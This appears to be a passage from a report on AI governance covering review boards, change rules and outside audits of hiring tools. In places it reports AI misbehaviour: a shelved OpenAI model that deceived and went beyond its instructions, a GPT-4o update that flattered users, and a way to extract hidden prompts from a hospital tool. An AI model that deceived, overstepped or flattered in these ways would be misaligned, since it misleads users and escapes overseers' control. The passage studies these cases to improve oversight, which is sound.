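A full review has six steps: intake, risk sorting, evidence, decision, conditions and expiry. At intake, a team tells the reviewers what it wants to launch or change, who supplies it and whom it affects. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) proposes that hospital leaders bring each new use of AI to a governance committee. The committee would also check new tools for regulatory approval, security and fit with the hospital's other systems.

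The reviewers then sort proposals by risk, because they cannot study everything equally closely. Canada's federal government does this with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places an automated decision system in one of four levels. The head of the department must approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at the fourth. The insurer might let a team leader approve new wording for a letter but have a full board review any change to the assessment agent.

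Evidence usually comes from several offices. At University Hospital Bonn, a plan to run a language model for radiology texts involved hospital management, the data protection officer, the information security officer, the compliance department and the works council, which represents employees. According to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), 22 radiologists also tried the model for a week in July 2025. A trial of that size can show whether a tool is useful and whether it fails often, but it reveals little about an error that occurs once in a thousand cases.

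The reviewers can approve the system, reject it or approve it with conditions. The insurer's board might let the new model settle only small claims, and require a handler to read every refusal for the first month. Each condition needs a person responsible for it, or nobody will notice if the handlers stop reading the refusals after a week. The approval can also expire after a set period, when the system must be reviewed again or taken out of use.

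### Getting risky systems to the reviewers

Reviewers can't assess a system they don't know about. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports a field study in a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI ("RAI") processes. The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found a more pressing problem: many practitioners felt the work had little to do with them and resisted it. The researchers warn against generalising from one organisation, but the same problem could easily arise elsewhere. Submitting a system for review is often left to the people who would most like to skip it, and a better form doesn't help if they never open it. The insurer could make its software refuse to put a model live without an approval number, although that would not have stopped the provider from replacing a model on its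 own machines.

Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital review in detail in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*. Their institute at Duke University Health System built Scout, a language-model tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites the source of each claim. In a randomised trial in late 2025, Scout cut task time by 37.6 per cent and met the trial's standard for accuracy. From January 2026, Duke's information security office examined whether patient data could leave Duke or leak from one patient's record to another, and whether users could push the model into harmful output.

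The testers could not extract other patients' data, but the review found four things to fix:

- An early version left it to Duke's main records system to decide who could open which record, and did not check this itself.
- An unusual way of substituting characters could reveal more of Scout's hidden instructions than the developers intended.
- One access group had grown beyond 500 users, and Duke needed a more scalable way to review it periodically.
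- The audit logs were not independently verifiable.

The institute resolved all four before the wider rollout. Security approval came on 3 April, and the compliance office and Duke's committee for clinical algorithms had given confirmation by 27 April. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts on 9 July.

This is good evidence that the review operated in practice, since it found real defects and the developers repaired them. The account doesn't show how much harm the defects would have caused, and the developers wrote it themselves. Duke also kept adding users during the review, including staff at its cancer and transplant centres, under a research protocol that required consent and training. The review therefore controlled only how widely people could use Scout.

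Users then created more to review by saving 752 tasks for reuse, only two of which had completed approval by the health system. Many of the rest are probably shortcuts that only one doctor uses, and Yeh and colleagues sensibly want more governance for tasks that more people use. But a popular saved task that leaves out part of the record could mislead many doctors, and an intake form for new systems and models would not catch it.

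### What reviewers know and how they judge

Reviewers may have too little evidence even when everyone cooperates. At the insurer's usual error rate, the old model would make about three serious errors on 3,000 claims. If the board rejected any new model that made seven or more, it would reject a model as good as the old one about 3 per cent of the time, which is tolerable. But it would also approve a model with twice the error rate 61 per cent of the time.

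A similar test on 30,000 claims would catch nearly every such model, but at ten minutes a claim, handlers would need 5,000 hours to work out the right answers. It is quicker to run both models on all 30,000 claims and have handlers reread only those on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 3 per cent, handlers would reread 900 claims, which would take 150 hours. This comparison misses errors that both models make, but those errors are no reason to prefer the old model.

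Reviewers also need expertise. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Early studies often found that teams tested for unfair treatment only after a public incident, if at all, while many studies since 2023 describe established routines. A few studies of finance, personnel and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it.

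Two boards with the same evidence may still decide differently. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes a company that assessed its algorithms in waves on nine dimensions, from reliability to leadership and culture. The company's definitions were still changing, and the assessors revised how they collected answers midway. The revision may well have improved the assessment, but results from earlier and later waves are not quite comparable.

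In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested the consistency of its peer review by having two committees independently judge 166 of the submitted papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and one committee would have rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. AI review boards might be more consistent because they don't have to ration a limited number of places, but they could also be less consistent, since the conference's reviewers at least shared a discipline and a review form.

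Conditions are hard to follow up when systems change quickly. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to keep documents current as models change, and that it is often unclear whose job this is. Some companies now count good documentation towards staff performance targets. This keeps the work going, but it may reward people for completing the file rather than acting on it. Similarly, a published Canadian impact assessment shows that a department answered the questions, but not that it changed or dropped a system because of the answers.

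Most of this research describes obstacles rather than measuring results. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, averaging 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. The hospital literature has a similar gap. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a review of 35 governance frameworks but describes real implementations as rare.

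### GPT-6.1 Astra and the power to refuse

OpenAI separates advice about releases from the decision to release. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the company's most capable models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. The committee's own power is less clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, which includes halting a release. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so these rules may have changed.

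In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company did so because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

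OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows outsiders that somebody at the company could stop an important product shortly before its launch, and that deception can be a reason to do so. The company gave up something of value, since observers expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

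But the public statements omit the test scores, the standard the model had to meet, who made the decision and whether staff kept using the model inside the company. OpenAI confirmed the refusal only after a newspaper had reported it, so there may be other refusals that outsiders do not know about. Nobody can say how much harm the model would have caused. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, but outsiders cannot tell how far the refusal made that model safer. They may learn more because OpenAI has begun to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

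A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so the refusal was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. It is harder for a company to refuse a model that its customers like.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI had faced that harder decision in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

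The combined update went through four kinds of checks before launch: automated tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and no automated launch test covered it, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company weighed the experts' doubts against the users' approval and decided to launch the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

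A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. The experts were right to have doubts, but that is easier to see afterwards. OpenAI does not report how often its experts feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, a rule to stop a launch whenever an expert has doubts would block many good updates.

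The harm lasted only a few days. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. Until then it had used its evaluations of deception mostly to track progress. Seventeen months later, deception was one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. This is what we would expect if the promise had changed how OpenAI makes decisions, but GPT-6.1 Astra may have been bad enough that the old process would have stopped it too.

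OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, this would require a full review every time a prompt is edited, which no organisation could carry out.

### When a change reopens the decision

Organisations therefore need a rule for which changes require a new review. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

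The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device prepare a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test and introduce them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

An expiry date ends an approval after a fixed period, whatever has happened since it was granted. For example, the EU Act requires some high-risk systems to have a certificate from an outside body, which lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III and at most five years for AI in regulated products.

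A performance threshold reopens the decision when a measurement passes a set limit. The measurement can cover what a system can do or how often it fails. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching that level meant the model needed stronger safeguards.

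The insurer's assistant is not a medical device and may not be high-risk under the EU Act, but the insurer could adopt any of these rules voluntarily. The table applies them to the overnight model replacement and to twelve monthly changes that each increase serious errors by 5 per cent. It assumes that the insurer reopens a decision only if errors rise by 10 per cent or more.

| Rule | Overnight model replacement | Twelve small changes |
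|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification | Reopens the decision if nobody foresaw the new model and it affects compliance, for example on accuracy | Probably never reopens it if staff judge each change alone |
| Change control plan | Breaches the plan, because nobody tested the model before the switch | Allows all twelve if each passes its own test |
| Yearly expiry | Reopens the decision after six months on average | Reopens it within a year, whatever the size of the changes |
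| Performance threshold | Reopens the decision once staff have measured the harm | Never reopens it if staff compare each version with the one before |

By the end of the year, the small changes would have raised serious errors from 100 a month to 180 (1.05¹² = 1.80), although no single change came near the limit. The remedy is to compare each version with the last one the board reviewed. The second change would then reopen the decision, because errors would be 10.25 per cent higher than in the approved version. Live monitoring would not show this increase, because a monthly count of 100 errors varies by about ten in either direction by chance, so the insurer would have to run both versions on the same set of past claims.

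The EU rule is partly circular, because the insurer cannot know whether the new model affects compliance until someone has tested it, and that testing is most of the work of a review. The duty also falls on whoever counts as the provider of the whole system, which could be the integrator or the insurer but probably not the company that replaced the model.

A change control plan sets the test for a change before anyone is impatient to make it. The insurer's plan might accept a new model only if handlers find it right at least as often as the old one where the two disagree. It might also require an explanation if the refusal rate for any type of claim moves by more than two percentage points. Under that rule, the insurer would have held back the new model until somebody explained why water-damage refusals rose from 8 to 12 per cent. A device maker controls its own software, but the insurer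 would need a contract that gives it notice of the change and time to test it. The insurer could also run a downloaded model on its own machines, as the hospital in Bonn does, so that the model changes only when its own staff change it.

A yearly expiry date would do little to limit the harm from the overnight replacement. If the new model wrongly refused 80 extra water-damage claims a month, it would refuse 480 during the average six-month wait for the expiry date. The date is still useful as a backstop for changes that nobody logged or measured.

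Some changes also have effects that the usual tests do not measure. Between May and July 2026, after Scout's approvals, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire record in favor of a two-year window. The median cost per task was $1.51 for searching the entire record and $0.13 for a 30-day window. A test that used only recent admissions would show no loss of accuracy, but a summary might now leave out an operation from 2019. A change like this would go to the reviewers under a plan that listed which records the tool can search as well as how well it performs.

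### Whether review is worth the delay

The case against review is that it certainly causes delay but has no proven benefit. Most of Duke's clinicians waited more than six months after the trial for a tool that cut the time a task took by over a third. Pre-launch checks also miss problems that soon appear in use. OpenAI's sycophantic model passed four kinds of check, and the problem became clear only after a weekend of real use. On this view, organisations should launch systems quickly, monitor them closely and be ready to roll them back.

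Reviewing a system before launch is worthwhile because faults are easiest to fix then. The insurer loses a few days if it finds the misread dates in a test, but a month after launch it has to trace the families, pay them and apologise. Some launches also cannot be reversed. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company cannot withdraw the model as it could if it only hosted it.

Both sides could be right about different changes. Leaving out staff time, a review is worth its delay if

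q × s × h × m > (1 − q) × b × d

where q is the share of changes that are harmful, s is the share of those that the review stops, h is the monthly harm from a bad change and m is how many months it would otherwise run. On the other side, b is the monthly benefit of a good change and d is the delay in months.

Suppose a bad model adds 80 wrongful refusals a month, a good one removes 40 serious errors a month, and the board stops half of the bad ones. If monitoring would expose a bad model within two weeks, a week's review is worthwhile only if more than one change in three is harmful, and a one-day review only if more than one in 16 is. If a bad model would run unnoticed for six months, a week's review is worthwhile if more than one change in 25 is harmful. Review therefore matters most where monitoring is weakest, as with errors that nobody complains about.

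A staged launch reduces the harm from delay because some people get the system before the review ends. Duke's early users could use Scout during the review, and their experience gave the developers evidence that no test could supply. These users and their patients also bore more of the risk. Duke's staff had consented, but people who make an insurance claim rarely get to choose whether a new model handles it.

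Conditions can keep costing money after the decision. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards as guiding the pace of its work, so at least one leading developer says it is willing to let safety measures affect its speed.

### Consistency, refusals and harm by type of change

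No one knows how consistently different review boards judge the same AI system. Researchers could give the same 30 files to ten boards and measure how often they agree on whether to approve a system and on what conditions. Some of the files should describe systems that later caused harm, with the outcome removed, because the boards could all agree and still be wrong.

Refusal rates are also missing, and they would be hard to interpret alone. If a board refuses 1 per cent of proposals, it may be a formality, or teams may fear it enough to bring only sound proposals. A useful count would therefore include the proposals that teams withdrew or changed before the decision, the conditions the board attached and the share of those conditions that somebody later checked. Outsiders know of one refusal at OpenAI in September 2026, but not how many models its reviewers considered.

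The largest research gap is how much harm each type of change causes. To measure this, an organisation would have to log every new model, edited prompt, updated document and adjusted threshold, and compare serious errors on the same cases before and after each change. If an insurer logged 100 prompt edits and found that five increased errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. Model replacements are rarer, perhaps a few a year, so many organisations would have to pool their records. Until they do, an insurer that reviews every new model but no prompt edits is guessing that new models cause more harm.

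## Audits by outsiders

A review can satisfy the insurer that its assistant is ready, but a family whose claim the assistant refused has little reason to take the insurer's word for it. An audit should give them something better. Three tests separate it from the checks that an organisation makes on itself:

1. The auditor is independent. They did not build or run the system, and they lose nothing if the result is bad.
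2. The auditor applies stated criteria, such as "no more than one serious error in 1,000 claims", which somebody set before the results came in.
3. The auditor reports a finding that others can rely on, with enough detail about the system, the data and the method for a regulator, a customer or a claimant to act on it.

The insurer's own staff fail the first test when they monitor wrongful refusals, however carefully they count. A review board may apply strict criteria, but it produces a decision for the insurer rather than a finding for outsiders. Internal audit teams are harder to classify. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, count their work as auditing, but note that companies seldom share the results and that outsiders do not see such teams as independent. An internal audit can still be useful to the insurer's directors, but the family cannot rely on it.

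### Auditing outputs and auditing processes

An output audit examines what a system does to people. An auditor of the claims assistant would take a sample of claims, work out the right answers and compare wrongful refusals between groups of claimants. The auditor would need the claims, the decisions and some facts about the claimants, or permission to submit test claims. Auditors call this black-box access, because they see only the system's inputs and outputs. To explain why the assistant errs, they would also need its prompts and perhaps the model's internal workings, which the insurer cannot see.

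A process audit examines how an organisation governs its systems. The auditor reads procedures, interviews staff and might, for example, sample last month's alerts to check whether anyone opened them. This requires access to documents and people but not to the model. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly a process audit. An insurer with good records could pass a process audit even though its assistant refuses valid claims. It could also pass an output audit in a good month even though nobody reads the alerts.

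An audit's findings can depend heavily on where the auditor looks. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a public employment agency in Barcelona whose staff use a bought-in platform to search for candidates and draw up shortlists. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were 79 per cent as likely as men to be shortlisted. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although this age group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Comparing success rates among candidates could not reveal this absence, because it leaves out people who never became candidates.

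The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor how its platform matches and ranks people. As a result, although the audit could show that disparities existed, it could not always show whether the software, the agency's staff or the employers had caused them.

### New York City's hiring law

The best-documented trial of compulsory AI audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. It covers software that screens or scores people for hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but need not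 cover age or disability.

The main measurement is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the insurer uses a screening tool to hire claims handlers in New York. Of 200 men who apply, the tool passes 100, or 50 per cent. Of 200 women, it passes 84, or 42 per cent. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The tool's ratio is just above that threshold.

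If a tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers rarely use the median as the cut-off. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could have a large disparity between groups at that cut-off and none at the median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might well be breaking others. Publishing the ratios was meant to let applicants avoid unfair tools and push employers to buy better ones.

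### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Publicity works only if people can find the audits. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers, notices to candidates from 13, and both from only 11. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weaker evidence about warehouses or shops.

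The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion, and employers judge for themselves whether that is true. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gives it more weight would need an audit. An employer with nothing on its website might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might be waiting for an auditor or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. The study therefore does not show that about 95 per cent of employers broke it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

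Later writers have not always kept to this distinction. Galdón-Clavell cites the study as showing that 5 per cent of "covered employers" had posted audits, but nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the study began. Most tools may be fair, although some auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. They also had clients who paid for an audit and never posted it.

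### What the published audits leave out

More reports were available by November 2024. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier study, because the two count different things. If an audit has 30 ratios, each with a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, there is about an even chance that at least one will.

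A larger problem was missing data, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. This affected 83 per cent of the audits, and in several of them applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest. Suppose another 100 people applied to the insurer without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 84/300, or 28 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.56. If the tool passed them all instead, women would become the most-selected group and the men's ratio would be 0.82. Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

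The law allows "test data" in place of real applicants' records when an employer has too few of them, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats anyone.

The law also lets auditors pool data from different employers and jobs, which can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. In total it passes 90 of 200 in each group, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1, although the ratio for finance jobs is 0.75.

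A hiring tool can have an acceptable average across jobs and still disadvantage a group in particular ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. Overall, the vendor's algorithms recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants that was unlikely to be due to chance. Those positions received about 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. American guidelines judge discrimination job by job, so an acceptable overall ratio gives an employer little protection, as Bana points out in an interview with Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's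 fair*. Like the New York audits, the study is weakened by missing data, with no race recorded for 60 per cent of applicants.

### State auditors check the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem when it looked at the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same 32.

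Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. No court or agency has confirmed them. All 32 companies had published something, and researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified these companies. The comparison does not cover employers that posted nothing, where breaches may be more common.

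The city had relied mostly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period (Hoodline (2026)). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP; *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that three of 12 were routed correctly. In one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also rarely know that software rejected them, so we can infer almost nothing from two complaints about how many people had grounds to complain.

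DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 possible breaches. Its defence was that resources were short and that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because the agency had hardly looked. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it did. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

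DCWP has more resources to enforce the law in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics, and lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine stressed enforcing existing laws against technology companies in a speech shortly before a City Council hearing in October. It is not yet clear how much of this effort will go to the hiring law.

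The Comptroller has also audited how the city governs its own AI, and in 2023 found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" at city agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had carried out the recommendations only in part. The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and started to assess risks. But it still had no complete inventory of its tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, and it relied on agencies to report their own tools. These audits examined processes, so they cannot show whether any tool harmed anyone. They do have an advantage over the hiring audits, because the auditor returned three years later to check what had changed.

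### Who pays, and how far auditors agree

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or in the result, but one who reports unfavorable results may not get next year's contract. Gerchick and colleagues mention one firm that declares whether a tool has "passed", and they found no published audit in which it said a tool had failed. This may be because the firm is lenient or because its clients publish only the audits they pass.

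Better evidence comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for some factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show the effect of the payment alone. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about fairness.

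Whoever pays can also influence what the auditor examines. Before the large study of pymetrics, the company had funded outside researchers, who inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. This result is compatible with the later findings, since a model can meet a constraint in training and still produce disparities among real applicants. The later researchers' contract barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing their work. In Barcelona, the funding terms restricted the audit to bias, although the auditor had also identified privacy and governance as possible risks.

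It is also unclear how often two auditors would reach the same result. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. But 54 per cent of the New York audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. They will probably disagree more over matters of judgement than over this simple calculation.

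In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) show how much a grade can depend on the auditor's judgement. In their example, taken from published tests, the old model GPT-4-0314 revealed email addresses from its context in 0, 51 and 84 per cent of trials, depending on how many examples of such leaks the testers had shown it first. Their firm, Eticas, grades by the worst result, and 84 per cent earns an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the three results would give 45 per cent, which is below the 60 per cent at which the firm's most severe rating begins. Using the worst result is sensible, because an attacker would use the method that works best. But the firm keeps most of its other thresholds private, so clients and regulators cannot easily check its grades or compare them with another auditor's.

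### When the system has changed since the audit

An audit describes a particular system over a particular period. The Barcelona data ended in September 2022, and the study appeared almost four years later. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of 2017 would have been badly out of date by 2022.

New York's yearly audits only partly address this. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a 2024 report, and some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. The reports also lacked version numbers. If a ratio moved from 0.85 to 0.78, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had changed the tool, different people had applied, or the auditor had counted differently.

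An output audit done in January would reveal little about how the insurer's assistant performed after the provider replaced its model in March. A process audit could stay useful for longer. If the auditor found in January that the insurer tests every new model on old claims before using it, that finding would still be relevant in March, provided the insurer had kept up the testing. But a claimant could learn from it only that the insurer had tested the new model, not that the model was accurate.

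### The defence of audits, and proposed repairs

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that Local Law 144 had not established an effective auditing regime. Weak audits can also do harm, because an applicant or employer might trust a weakly audited tool more than one with no audit. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases", although the published version of the audit did not seem to state how many applicants were in each group.

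Even so, outsiders have found problems that insiders missed or did not report. State auditors found possible breaches that the city had overlooked, and independent researchers found disparities in particular jobs that did not show up in pymetrics' own averages. We know about the weaknesses of the New York audits only because the law made employers publish the results. Having audits is still better than leaving the public to rely on vendors' claims about their own products.

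Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had also led some employers to stop using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. This may not have helped applicants, because human recruiters can discriminate too and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

Most of the proposed fixes concern the rules around the auditor. Accreditation would give auditors a licence that could be revoked, and could forbid employers to shop around for a favourable opinion. It would work poorly until the profession agrees on methods, since an accrediting body needs a standard to hold auditors to. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to register an audit with the agency before they use a tool, and the agency to keep every report in one public place, with version numbers. People would no longer have to search company websites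 for audits, but employers could still decide that the law does not apply to them. A stricter rule could require every employer to declare whether it uses such a tool, making failure to declare a breach, and could penalise false declarations.

Wider access would let auditors look for causes. A vendor could protect most of its trade secrets by letting auditors run any test they like through a remote connection instead of handing over the model. Auditors would still need applicants' or claimants' personal data to compare groups, and each extra copy of that data can leak.

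Continuous testing is the most direct way to audit systems that change. The insurer's auditor could keep a secret set of old claims and run it on every new version, so that findings would be days old instead of months old. Galdón-Clavell similarly argues for measuring fairness regularly across the whole hiring process. But staying independent becomes harder as an auditor gets closer to daily operation, because an auditor who helps fix the assistant every week will eventually be auditing their own work.

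### Staff who talk to outside evaluators

Auditors also depend on employees, who know which tests went badly and which questions to ask. A dispute at OpenAI shows how sensitive this contact can be. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company dismissed three researchers after accusing them of breaking its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

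The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them reported being told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The researcher said that talking to METR was part of the job.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements what the researchers shared or whether they broke a rule. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as details of an unfixed security flaw, even from an evaluator it trusts. But if employees do not know what they may share, the cautious ones may tell evaluators nothing. A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could list what staff may discuss, name someone to decide unclear cases within a day, and protect anyone who follows it.

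### Agreement, missed problems and improvement

Researchers have not measured how far auditors of AI systems agree. A study could give ten firms the same system, data and question, then compare their ratios, their grades and the problems they list. The system's owner should pay some of the firms and a neutral fund should pay the others, so that the study can also show how much the source of payment affects the results.

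No one knows what share of serious problems audits miss. In the pymetrics data, an auditor who checked ten positions at random would have had about a one in three chance of missing every position with adverse impact on Black applicants (0.894¹⁰ = 0.33). Researchers could measure the share directly by planting known faults in a copy of a system and counting how many the auditors find with black-box access, with access to the model and with access to staff. They should also count false findings.

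It is hardest to establish whether audits cause systems to improve. The gap in Barcelona narrowed by 5.2 percentage points before the independent audit. If an auditor had visited in 2018, the agency might have credited the audit with the improvement. In New York, employers with bad results can stop publishing, so the published ratios could rise even if the tools stay the same. A New York City Council law, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how these tools affect employees, but the study may not cover applicants whom the tools screened out. A useful measurement would follow every audited tool, including those whose owners publish nothing, and record its impact ratio for each job before and after the audit. It would then compare the change with that in similar unaudited tools.

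## Reporting and investigating incidents

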